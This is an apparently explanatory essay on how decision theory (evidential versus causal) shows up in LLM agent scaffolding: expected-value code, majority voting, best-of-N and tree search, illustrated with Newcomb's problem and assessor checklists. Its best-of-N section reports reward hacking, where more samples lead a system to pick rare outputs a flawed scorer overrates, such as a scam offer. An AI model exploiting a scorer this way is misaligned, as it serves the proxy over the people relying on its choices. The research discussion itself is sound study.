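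The ranking can also bring back a link between action and state that the forecasts left out. Take the states "full" and "empty" at 50% each, and suppose the model values an outcome less when the action and the state don't fit together. Taking both boxes and finding the million is a case of this, because a good predictor makes it rare. If the model multiplied each payoff by P(s | a) / P(s), it would use 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for combinations that fit and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for those that don't. The code would then compute:

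- One box: 0.5 × 1,800,000 + 0.5 × 0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.5 × 200,200 + 0.5 × 1,800 = $101,000

These figures match EDT's exactly, even though the code's forecasts do not include the action. A model is unlikely to apply this factor precisely. But DeLLMa's rankings seem to depend on likelihood in at least some cases, so someone who inspects only the forecasts could attribute the wrong decision theory to the system.

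### Giving the forecaster the action

A programmer who wants to control the supposition can include the action in the request for a probability. In a simplified version of the program, where `total` starts at zero for every action, the change is in line 3:

```
1  for a in actions:
2      for s in states:
3          p = number(ask(FORECAST, s, a), default=0.5)
4          total[a] += p * utility(s, a)
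5  best = max(actions, by=total)
```

DeLLMa's design corresponds to `ask(FORECAST, s)`, without the `a`. If `a` is added, the model could report either P(s | a) or P(s | do(a)). The code is the same for both, so only the text of FORECAST can specify which one to report.

The prompt for P(s | a) should present the action as news: "You learn that the agent took only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box contained $1,000,000?" The correct answer is 0.9, or 0.1 if the prompt says that the agent took both boxes.

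For P(s | do(a)), the prompt has to cut the action off from its usual causes. It might read: "After the predictor had finished, a device it knew nothing about made the agent take only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box contained $1,000,000?" The answer should be the same if the device made the agent take both boxes. The table assumes a probability of 0.5 and lists the value of taking one box first.

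| States the model lists | No action in the forecast | P(s \| a) | P(s \| do(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full or empty | $500,000 against $501,000 | $900,000 against $101,000 | $500,000 against $501,000 |
| Predictor right or wrong | $900,000 against $101,000 | $900,000 against $101,000 | $500,000 against $501,000 |

With the action in the forecast, the list of states no longer affects the result. Under the intervention, the predictor is right about a one-box choice only if it forecast one box, which has a probability of 0.5, and the same goes for two boxes. The 90% figure doesn't apply, because it describes choices the agent makes in its usual way.

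All this depends on the model answering the intended question. "If the agent takes one box, how likely is the million?" is as ambiguous as the purchasing agent's "if we order this". If a model is asked for P(s | a), it might answer 0.5 for both actions, on the grounds that the money is already either in the box or not. The program would then follow CDT although it is documented as using EDT. If the model is asked to suppose that someone makes the agent take one box, it might answer 0.9, on the grounds that such a good predictor would have foreseen this too. The prompt therefore has to mention that the device acted after the prediction and without the predictor's knowledge.

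A model might also repeat the 90% from the problem for both actions. One box would then score $900,000 and two boxes $901,000, so the code would choose two boxes, as CDT does, but only because the model misread the question.

Programmers can catch some of these errors with simple checks. If a state was settled before the choice, the model's answers under do(a) must be the same for every action. Its answers for P(s | a), weighted by the probability of each action, must average to its forecast without an action. For example, if an agent takes one box half the time, and the answers are 0.9 for one box and 0.1 for two, the forecast should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the model acts on the same probabilities when it chooses for itself. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found medical cases where models' actions revealed information missing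 from their stated beliefs.

### Savage and Jeffrey on states and acts

DeLLMa's formula is close to one that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and the agent uses the same state probabilities for all acts. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* describes the resulting table, in which the agent chooses the row and the state of the world determines the column. This setup requires states that don't depend on the acts.

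Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing at 100, failing at 0, and the effort of studying at −10. A program lists the states "pass" and "fail" and gives passing a 60% chance whether or not she studies. Studying then scores 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and not studying scores 60. Not studying would win by 10 at any other chance of passing too, because the program leaves out that studying helps. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends not studying here.

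Savage's theory can handle the case if the states describe how passing depends on studying. Say there is a 30% chance that she would pass either way, a 50% chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 20% chance that she would fail either way. Studying then scores 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying scores 0.3 × 100 = 30. DeLLMa's code could do this calculation, but its model would have to list states of this unusual kind.

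"Independent of the acts" is clear enough in the exam, but in Newcomb's problem it could mean that the choice doesn't affect the state or that the choice isn't evidence about it. The choice doesn't cause the box to be full, but it is evidence about whether the box is full. If the state is instead "the predictor was right", the choice is no evidence about it, since the probability is 90% either way, but for a given forecast the choice determines whether the predictor was right. So Savage's formula gives CDT's answer if the states must be causally independent of the acts, and EDT's if they must be evidentially independent. DeLLMa asks the model for factors without requiring either kind of independence, so the model can list either kind of state.

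The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the requirement in 1965. In his theory, acts are propositions like any others, and the value of an act is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by P(s | a). This is EDT's formula. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that it improves on Savage's because it can handle states that depend probabilistically on acts. It also gives the same result however the states are divided, which is why the P(s | a) column of the table has the same entry twice.

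Using P(s | a) requires the agent to have probabilities for its own acts, since the definition contains P(a). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. Elliott's *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* also argues that an agent can have them. An outside observer can estimate them for a program by running it many times and counting how often it takes each action, but this gives no reliable figure for what would follow an action that the program never takes.

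Using Jeffrey's framework doesn't commit anyone to EDT. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that a later version of the framework can accommodate several forms of CDT. The paper also objects that Savage's theory makes agents rank acts that are clearly impossible. DeLLMa can similarly make its model rank something impossible, as it did with the agent who takes both boxes after a correct forecast and still finds the million.

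### A check-list for expected-value code

Answering these questions requires the program, its prompts and some records of its runs. The records are necessary because the model may list different states on each run.

1. **Are there probabilities of states at all?** If the code only adds up ratings, as in DecisionFlow, or compares learned scores, as in RaDAgent, it contains no supposition to classify. The supposition, if there is one, is in whatever produced the scores.

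2. **Does the request for a probability include the action?** Look at what the program passes to the forecaster, including any earlier conversation, since the model may have seen the action there. If the action is missing, every action gets the same forecast and the answer to the next question becomes decisive.

3. **What are the states, and who wrote them?** For each one, ask whether the action could cause it and whether the action would be evidence for it. If neither holds, EDT and CDT agree. If the action could cause it and the forecast leaves the action out, the program may be making the student's mistake, which is a bug under either theory.

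4. **What exactly does the prompt suppose?** "You learn that the agent did a" asks for P(s | a), and "something outside the situation made the agent do a" asks for P(s | do(a)). A bare "if" leaves it to the model. Compare the answers across actions for a state that was already settled.

5. **Where do the utilities come from?** Check whether the scorer sees the forecasts, and whether its explanations mention how likely an outcome is. If so, likelihood may count twice or bring in evidence that the forecasts exclude. If the utilities come from rankings, check that large differences in value survive.

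6. **Does the program carry out the action with the highest total?** Some programs only pass it to the model as advice. When Vatsa and Eiers had their code suggest to a coding agent when to stop, the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions.

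## Where estimates for untried actions come from

A program that executes the action with the highest expected value needs an estimate for every action on its list, but it observes the outcome of only one. The purchasing agent may score five offers and then place a single order. The other four scores also influenced the choice, but nothing that happens afterwards shows whether they were right. The same code can behave like an EDT agent, a CDT agent or neither, depending on where the scores come from.

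### An argument that such code follows EDT

The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes how to build an agent from a sequence-prediction model. A developer trains the model on records of actions, states of the world and rewards, including the total reward still to come. To choose an action, a program adds each possible action to the record in turn, has the model predict the total reward, and executes the action with the highest prediction. The post concludes that this is an EDT agent by definition, because it picks the action that is the best evidence of high utility. It suggests that a training method from DeepMind would produce a CDT agent instead.

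In the comments on the post, Caspar Oesterheld accepts that maximising E[U | a], the expected utility given the action, seems to give an EDT agent. But Oesterheld thinks most of the difficulty lies in how the model learned its predictions, which the post takes as given.

### A false prediction that nothing corrects

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. Its predictor estimates $5 for taking the five and $0 for taking the ten, so the code takes the five and receives $5, as predicted. The estimate for the ten is wrong, but the agent never takes the ten, so no result contradicts it, however many times the agent faces the choice. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a formal version of this five-and-ten problem and identifies the obstacle that untaken actions are not observable.

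The problem gets worse if the agent can predict itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent certain it will take the five gives the ten a probability of zero, so calculating P(s | a) for the ten means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate. The agent might believe it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect terrible results from a good action.

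The same thing can happen when an agent shops. Suppose its scorer correctly estimates that a large retailer's offers are worth 52 on average, but estimates 30 for a small seller whose offers are actually worth 64. The agent buys from the retailer every time and gets 12 less on each order than it would from the small seller.

The usual fix is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action at random. If 10 of the next 200 orders go to the small seller, their results will average about 64, and a scorer retrained on those results should rank the sellers correctly. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not know when it is about to explore. Otherwise it may treat exploratory actions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary actions.

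A few trials of an action may not be enough for a system to learn when to use it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key fails twice. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. When the initial training games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, the models did not learn it in any of 90 runs. Reinforcement learning also cut the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. At the 1-in-232 level, the models did learn to switch in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as much training.

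### Learning from an expert who saw more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the DeepMind paper that the post cites, is about a different fault. In one example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Every opened box in the recordings of the expert therefore contains the prize, and a model that learns from them without seeing what the expert knew estimates P(prize | a) = 1 for both boxes. For an agent that has no idea where the prize is, the chance is only 1/2.

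For example, suppose the prize is worth $100, the frog is worth −$150, and walking away is worth $0. The scorer assigns $100 to opening either box, so the code opens one. The real expected value of opening a box is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $150 = −$25, so the agent should have walked away.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system must treat its own actions as interventions. This gives P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, and they stress that calculating it requires knowing what causes what. Oesterheld sees the fault as an ordinary change of circumstances between training and use. If X is the location of the prize, the expert's data follow

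P(X, U | a) = P(X | a) × P(U | a, X)

The new agent chooses without knowing X, so its action no longer carries information about X, and the first factor should be P(X). This gives the same answer as do(a), so an EDT agent with the right probabilities would walk away too.

This seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and it undermines the post's claim about CDT.

Someone can use do(a) to correct for an expert's extra knowledge without also using it in Newcomb's problem, where the link between action and prediction persists after training. Oesterheld also finds nothing causal in DeepMind's training method, in which the model writes part of a sequence and then learns to predict how an expert would continue it.

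Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a remedy of this sort. They trained a model to open a padlock with 15 switches, using examples from experts who knew the code. Five of the switches had a new setting in every game, which was hidden from the model. The model learned that whenever an expert flipped one of these switches, it ended up right, and predicted the same for its own flips. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly corrected its predictions.

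### Exploration in Newcomb-like settings

Exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, but it can push an agent towards CDT's choices when others predict its behaviour. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy, including its probabilities for each action, as well as on the action it takes. Their main theorem concerns model-free agents, which keep an estimate Q(a | s) of the future reward for each action a in each state s and update it from experience. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected value of taking a in s while following policy π. The theorem has two conditions:

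- **The agent is greedy in the limit.** For every δ > 0, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is at least δ below the highest one goes to zero.
- **Its estimates are accurate in the limit.** If its policy converges to some policy π, its estimates converge to q_π.

If both conditions hold and the policy converges to π, π is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. That means every action π takes with positive probability in such a state has the highest q_π(a | s) of the available actions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy converges, and Bell and colleagues give cases in which it can't converge.

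In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. An agent that takes one box 95% of the time averages 9.5 when it takes one box and 14.5 when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often. Both averages fall as p falls, but the gap stays at 5. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns 5 per round, while always taking one box would earn 10.

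*Embedded Agency* has a similar case about someone applying to be a security guard. The applicant might gain from stealing once, unpredictably, because an interviewer who can read the applicant's character wouldn't foresee it. But the interviewer would foresee regular theft and wouldn't hire an applicant who would steal habitually.

The result is weaker if the estimates are accurate only for actions that the agent keeps taking. Bell and colleagues can then prove only weak ratifiability, which requires all the actions that the policy takes to be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action passes, including one that always one-boxes. The result also requires the predictor to respond to the policy rather than to the individual action. If the predictor foresees 90% of the actual choices, exploratory ones included, one-box trials earn far more on average, and the agent learns to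 take one box. A forecaster who reruns a system that samples its outputs is closer to the predictor that Bell and colleagues assume if the rerun uses fresh random draws, but can foresee the action itself if it copies the system's draws.

An agent can avoid the problem by assigning values to policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, which compares different probabilities of taking one box. With prizes of 10 and 1, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It knew the prizes and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its choice rule, not its learning.

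### Models that never explored the task

The theorem gives no reason to expect two-boxing from a language model that has never practised the task. Experience has not moved such a model's estimates towards the true values, so we can't assume the second condition holds. The model's predictions come from text and from training on other tasks, so the code may take one box or both, depending on which of the familiar arguments the model has learned.

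Many language models have been through reinforcement learning elsewhere, but usually by methods that directly adjust the probabilities of outputs. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch in general. A score for an action untried in this task may therefore reflect experience with other actions.

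The theorem becomes more relevant if a developer keeps retraining the scorer on the results of the system's own choices. Even then, a high temperature makes the proposer's suggestions more varied but doesn't make the system explore, because `max` always discards the low-scoring suggestions and the system never observes their results.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows its own reasons gets no further evidence from its action. In the smoking case, where smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, suppose the gene affects smoking only through a craving (the "tickle"), and a person notices that she has the craving. Then P(s | a, tickle) = P(s | tickle), and she learns nothing more about the gene from her choice. If 80% of people with the craving get cancer whether they smoke or not, smoking scores 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining scores −8, so EDT now recommends smoking,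 as CDT does.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a more general version by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, in which the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires takes the place of the craving. Fallenstein applies the point to AI, arguing that a system that knows its own utility function and takes that into account would handle the smoking case correctly. Sjölander makes the related argument that if an agent's theory and beliefs fully determine its action, the gene can influence the action only through them.

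The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that an agent thinking about Newcomb's problem might get stuck, leaning towards one box without ever settling. Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop examining its own inclinations just because the options look equally good, and that if it continues, it ends up taking both boxes. But Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail when the agent believes hidden factors influence its choice, for instance when the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides.

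A scorer that is given only the action can't use this defence, because the reasons for the action are in the proposer's input, its reasoning and the selection rule. If a scorer with the expert's data is given only "the agent opens box 1", it will predict a prize. Adding that the agent doesn't know where the prize is could be enough to lower the predicted probability to 1/2.

Newcomb's problem is harder, because the predictor may have run the whole system, and no prompt can describe everything in the system's weights. But if the predictor used only the system's instructions, and the scorer has read them too, the scorer might correctly put the chance of a full box at 0.9 for either action. Taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more, so the code would take both even though it uses P(s | a), and someone who saw only the choice might mistake the rule for CDT.

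### What an assessor should record

The assessor should record who chose the actions in the scorer's training data and what information they had. For example, experienced buyers may have placed orders based on phone calls to the seller that the log doesn't record. If the scorer is a general language model whose training data are secret, the assessor should enter "unknown", and the model's predictions need direct testing.

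The assessor should also record whether the scorer's estimates account for how the system will choose later actions. Douglas and colleagues show why with a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. A scorer trained on random players correctly estimates that such players win 1/4 of the time after opening with a diamond and 1/2 of the time after opening with a heart, so code that takes the highest score opens with a heart. But if the same code had opened with a diamond, it would have picked diamonds in both later rounds and been certain to win, so the 1/4 estimate is wrong for this system.

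Finally, the logs should show every candidate, its score and whether the system executed it, so the assessor can count how often low-scoring actions are tried. In the card game, retraining on the system's own results wouldn't help if the system never opened with a diamond. The logs should also record why each exception happened. When a user overrules the agent and buys from the small seller, the system gets a result for a rejected action, but the user may have chosen that seller only after calling to check that the part was in stock.

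## When the code takes a majority vote or the best of several samples

A lot of scaffolding code uses no probabilities. Majority voting and best-of-N contain nothing like P(s | a) or P(s | do(a)), yet switching between these two methods can change whether an agent takes one box or two.

### What a majority vote maximises

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, in which a program prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. The program counts only the final answers, so two samples that reach "take one box" by incompatible arguments both count as votes for that answer.

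Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that this is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation and speech recognition. That method returns the answer with the highest expected gain, where the gain G(a, b) measures how well answer a agrees with another answer b that the model might have given:

EU(a) = Σ p(b) × G(a, b), summed over all answers b

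Here p(b) is the probability that the model outputs b. Let the gain be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Then every term except the one for b = a is zero, so EU(a) = p(a). The answer with the highest expected utility is therefore the one the model is most likely to output. The share of votes for a is an estimate of p(a), and the program picks the answer with the largest share.

In this sense a majority vote maximises expected utility. But the sum is over answers the model might give, not over states of the world, and the utility comes from agreeing with another sample. In Newcomb's problem, the calculation includes neither the money nor the chance that the box is full. It also uses the same probability p(b) for each answer b, whichever answer the program returns, so the vote itself involves no evidential or causal supposition.

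What the vote does is amplify. Suppose there are two possible actions and 60% of samples favour the first. A vote among five samples picks it with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

With 25 samples this rises to 85%, and with 101 samples to 98%. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general lower bound. If there are m possible answers and the most common one leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote among K samples returns the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2). For two possible answers, 101 samples and a margin of 0.2, the bound is 87%, below the actual 98%. Voting is much less reliable when the margin is small. If each sample has a 51% chance of picking one action and a 49% chance of picking the other, a vote among 101 samples picks the more common action only 58% of the time.

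Voting also makes a system easier to predict. If 60% of samples choose one box, an independent rerun matches the original choice 52% of the time with one sample and 96% of the time with a majority vote of 101. The number of samples is a setting in the code, so a programmer who raises it to improve accuracy also helps anyone who predicts the system by running a copy.

Majority voting makes a model's most common choice even more common, but that choice may not come from the model's most common way of reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's samples reason as CDT does, 35% as EDT does and 25% as functional decision theory does. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, and smoking in the smoking case, as CDT does. One-boxing therefore gets 60% of the votes and smoking gets 65%. With enough samples, the system almost always takes one box and smokes. Someone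 who saw only those choices would attribute functional decision theory to the system, even though it is the least common way of reasoning among the samples.

### When the most common answer is a bad choice

Suppose an agent can deploy a software update or hold it back. Deploying gains 10 if the update works and loses 100 if it has a fault, and holding it back is worth 0. The chance of a fault is 15%, so the expected value of deploying is

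0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

The agent should hold the update back. But if 60% of samples favour deploying, a majority vote over five samples favours deploying 68% of the time, and taking more samples makes this mistake more likely. The size of the possible loss affects the result only if the model considered it when producing each sample.

Asking the model whether the update has a fault doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true chance of a fault is 15%, and 15% of samples answer "yes." A five-sample vote then returns "no" 97% of the time, and code that deploys after a "no" will lose money on average. Calculating the expected value of deploying requires the 15%, but the vote returns only the majority answer.

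Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney (2026), in *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design*, prove when a majority vote is the best possible rule. They consider several sites, such as laboratories, that each recommend one experiment out of L. The vote is optimal if:

- All wrong choices are equally bad.
- Each option is equally likely to be the right one before anyone votes.
- Every voter recommends the right option with the same probability α, and each wrong option with the same smaller probability β.
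- Given which option is right, the voters' recommendations are independent.

Under these conditions, if option j gets n of M votes, the probability of seeing those votes when j is right is αⁿ × β^(M − n). Since α is larger than β, this probability grows with n, so the option with the most votes is the most likely to be right.

The update does not meet the first condition. With two options and unequal losses, an agent should deploy only if the odds against a fault are better than 10 to 1. A 15% chance of a fault gives odds of less than 6 to 1.

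Nagananda and colleagues also show that a majority vote can favor a weaker option when voters differ in reliability. In their example, three sites each recommend one of three experiments. Two sites that are right only 36% of the time recommend the first experiment, and a site that is right 90% of the time recommends the second. The first experiment wins the vote, although the second has an 89% chance of being the best.

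Samples from one model with one prompt are equally reliable, but they don't meet the independence condition, because a misconception in the weights makes the same mistake more likely in all of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45%, and its accuracy had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples. When a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return that answer.

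Voting still helped, since a single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. More than half of the vote's successes came on problems where most attempts failed. The wrong attempts produced many different answers, so the right answer could win with a minority of the votes.

### Counting votes for actions

A program has to determine which actions are the same before it can count them. If nine samples include three for "take one box", two for "open only the opaque box" and four for "take both boxes", a program that compares the text will take both boxes, while one that recognises the first two as the same action will take one box. Lee and colleagues used another model call to group equivalent actions. The "match" that defines the vote's utility therefore depended partly on the model's weights, although code did the counting.

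Lee and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the number of samples. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one sample per step to 43.2% with ten, and was 43.0% with twenty. On the 300 tasks on real websites, it fell steadily from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty, again in single runs. They suspect that similar actions worded differently were still splitting the vote.

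A later system counts the votes first and calls the arbiter only when they are split. An assessor of such a system needs a log of which component chose at each step, because a decision theory is most likely to matter at the steps where the votes are split.

A program can also take a vote across the results of whole runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered.

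A unanimity rule suits cases where doing nothing is safe. If the update required five "deploy" samples out of five, the agent would deploy only 8% of the time instead of 68%. That is better here, but the result still depends on how often the model favours deploying. If the chance of a fault fell to 1% and the model favoured deploying just as often as before, the agent would still hold the update back 92% of the time.

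### How best-of-N gives the scorer control

In best-of-N, the code picks the sample that a scorer rates highest instead of counting votes. Suppose the proposer suggests one-boxing in 10% of its samples, and the scorer always rates one-boxing above two-boxing. The system then takes one box whenever at least one of the N samples suggests it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 65% for ten samples and 88% for twenty. A majority vote over the same samples would almost always take both boxes, as the last two columns show.

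| Samples | Vote picks an action with a 60% share | Vote picks an action with a 10% share | Best-of-N picks an action with a 10% share that the scorer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 11 | 75% | 0.03% | 69% |
| 25 | 85% | under 0.001% | 93% |
| 101 | 98% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |

As N grows, the output of best-of-N depends more on the scorer and less on the proposer. If the scorer rates one-boxing higher because it estimates P(s | a), the system increasingly behaves as EDT recommends, even though nine in ten proposals are for two-boxing. But the scorer can only choose among the actions it receives. With ten samples, 35% of runs include no proposal to one-box, so the scorer can't change the result. If the proposer never suggests one-boxing, more samples won't help. The 35% figure assumes independent samples. If one call returns a list of ten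 options, the model may deliberately include both actions, and the system will then always take the one the scorer rates higher.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proposer's influence. At each turn of a task in a computer terminal, a generator proposes several actions, and a more capable model picks the one it judges most likely to make real progress. With Qwen3.6-35B as the generator, the success rate on 89 tasks rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. The two models used as selectors solve more than 80% of these tasks when they act alone, although those figures come from a different harness. The system gained only a small part of the selectors' advantage by having them choose among a weaker model's proposals.

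Bhandari and colleagues compared each selector's picks with random draws from the same candidates, to separate the selector's preferences from the mix of actions the generator produced. The selectors picked actions that edited a file or ran a test more often than chance, and actions that only read something less often. With these selectors, agents took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight.

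Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score or adding five to each one doesn't change which sample it picks, so we can't tell from its choices whether the scores are expected utilities.

### Weighted voting

Weighted voting combines the two rules. The program adds up the scores of the samples that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three of ten samples answer "one box" and score 0.9 each, while the other seven answer "both boxes" and score 0.3 each. One-boxing wins 2.7 to 2.1. If the two-boxing samples score 0.4 each instead, two-boxing wins 2.8 to 2.7, even though each one-boxing sample still scores more than twice as high as each two-boxing sample.

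*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how, as the number of samples grows, a score-weighted vote converges on the answer with the highest product of probability and average score. An action that appears in 10% of samples therefore needs an average score more than nine times as high as its only rival's to win. Taking more samples doesn't lower this threshold, whereas in best-of-N an action with even a slightly higher score eventually wins.

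The result of a weighted vote depends on both the sizes of the scores and their zero point. If 1 is added to each score in the first example, two-boxing wins by 9.1 to 5.7. A programmer who changes the rating scale from 0–10 to 1–11 may therefore change the result without meaning to. In an expected-utility calculation, by contrast, adding a constant to every utility never changes the choice.

*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version without this problem. In its simplest form, each vote is weighted by exp(score / β), where β is a number the programmer sets. If β is very large, all votes count about equally and the rule is a majority vote. If β is close to zero, the highest-scoring sample outweighs all the others and the rule is best-of-N. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the system takes one box if β is below about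 0.71 and both boxes if it is above. An inventory of the system should list β next to the selection rule, because β determines how far the scorer can override the proposer.

### What happens when the scorer makes mistakes

The purchasing agent's scoring formula gave a probable scam a higher score than an honest offer. Suppose such a scam appears in only 1% of the samples, because the prompt warns against sellers with bad reviews, but gets the highest score whenever it appears. With N samples, the agent buys from the scammer with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, the same formula as for one-boxing. This is 5% for five samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Taking more samples makes the agent more likely to choose a rare action that the scorer rates highly, whether or not the action is good.

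In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly common conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as N grows. It may keep rising or keep falling, but it typically rises and then falls. The fall is called over-optimisation of the scorer, or reward hacking.

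Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured accuracy when a learned scorer picks the best of several samples from a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A scorer that is accurate on average can still cause such a fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a scorer by its average error on the proposer's ordinary outputs, and prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. The average is a poor guide to the scorer's error on the rare outputs that a large N finds.

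But the fall need not appear at the sample counts most agents use. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language-model judge picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions. The improvement over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with forty. The judges were much larger than Yu and colleagues' scorer, and forty samples are far fewer than 512. Another language model graded the results and may share some of the judges' mistakes.

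Yu and colleagues reduced the fall by subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the score. They trained a small network on the proposer's typical outputs and used its prediction error to measure how unusual a new output was. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1% at 512 samples. In a decision problem, the penalty could also give the proposer back some influence over the choice. If one-boxing is rare among the proposals, the penalty may lower its score just because it is rare, and this might switch the system's choice from one box to both.

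An assessor who tests the scorer's supposition by having it rate two short answers, "take one box" and "take both boxes", may fail to predict the system's choice when N is high. Suppose the scorer usually prefers two boxes, but one proposal in a hundred argues for one box so persuasively that the scorer gives that proposal the top rating. With five samples, the system takes one box about 5% of the time, and with 500 it almost always does. The assessor should have the scorer rate full proposals from the system's own logs, including the rare ones, and use the same N as the deployed system.

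## When the code searches a tree of actions

Voting and best-of-N choose one action at a time, but the value of a first step often depends on what the agent does next. Some scaffolding code therefore searches several steps ahead, using a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action that leads from one situation to another. Because the agent will also choose at the later nodes, the code needs an assumption about those choices. Two programs with the same probabilities and utilities can select different actions if their assumptions about the agent's later choices differ.

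### How the search works

Many of these programs use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became known through programs that play Go. The code repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** The code starts at the root (the present situation) and follows branches down to a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion.** A model proposes several actions at that node, and each becomes a new branch.
3. **Simulation.** The code continues from one of the new nodes until the task ends or the path reaches a depth limit. The path then gets a return, such as a score from 0 to 1.
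4. **Backpropagation.** The code passes the return back up the path and updates the value of every action on it, usually by averaging.

During selection, the code has to balance actions that have done well against actions that it has hardly tried. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In situation s, it follows the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

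Q(s, a) is the average return of a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term grows each time the search visits s without trying a. The programmer sets w, the exploration constant.

Suppose the purchasing agent can look for the dishwasher part by typing the part number or browsing the shop's categories. Let w be 1, and let each return measure how good the resulting purchase would be. The search tries each action once and then follows UCT.

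| Pass | UCT, part number | UCT, browsing | Action tried | Return | New average for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Part number | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | – | – | Browsing | 0.7 | 0.70 |
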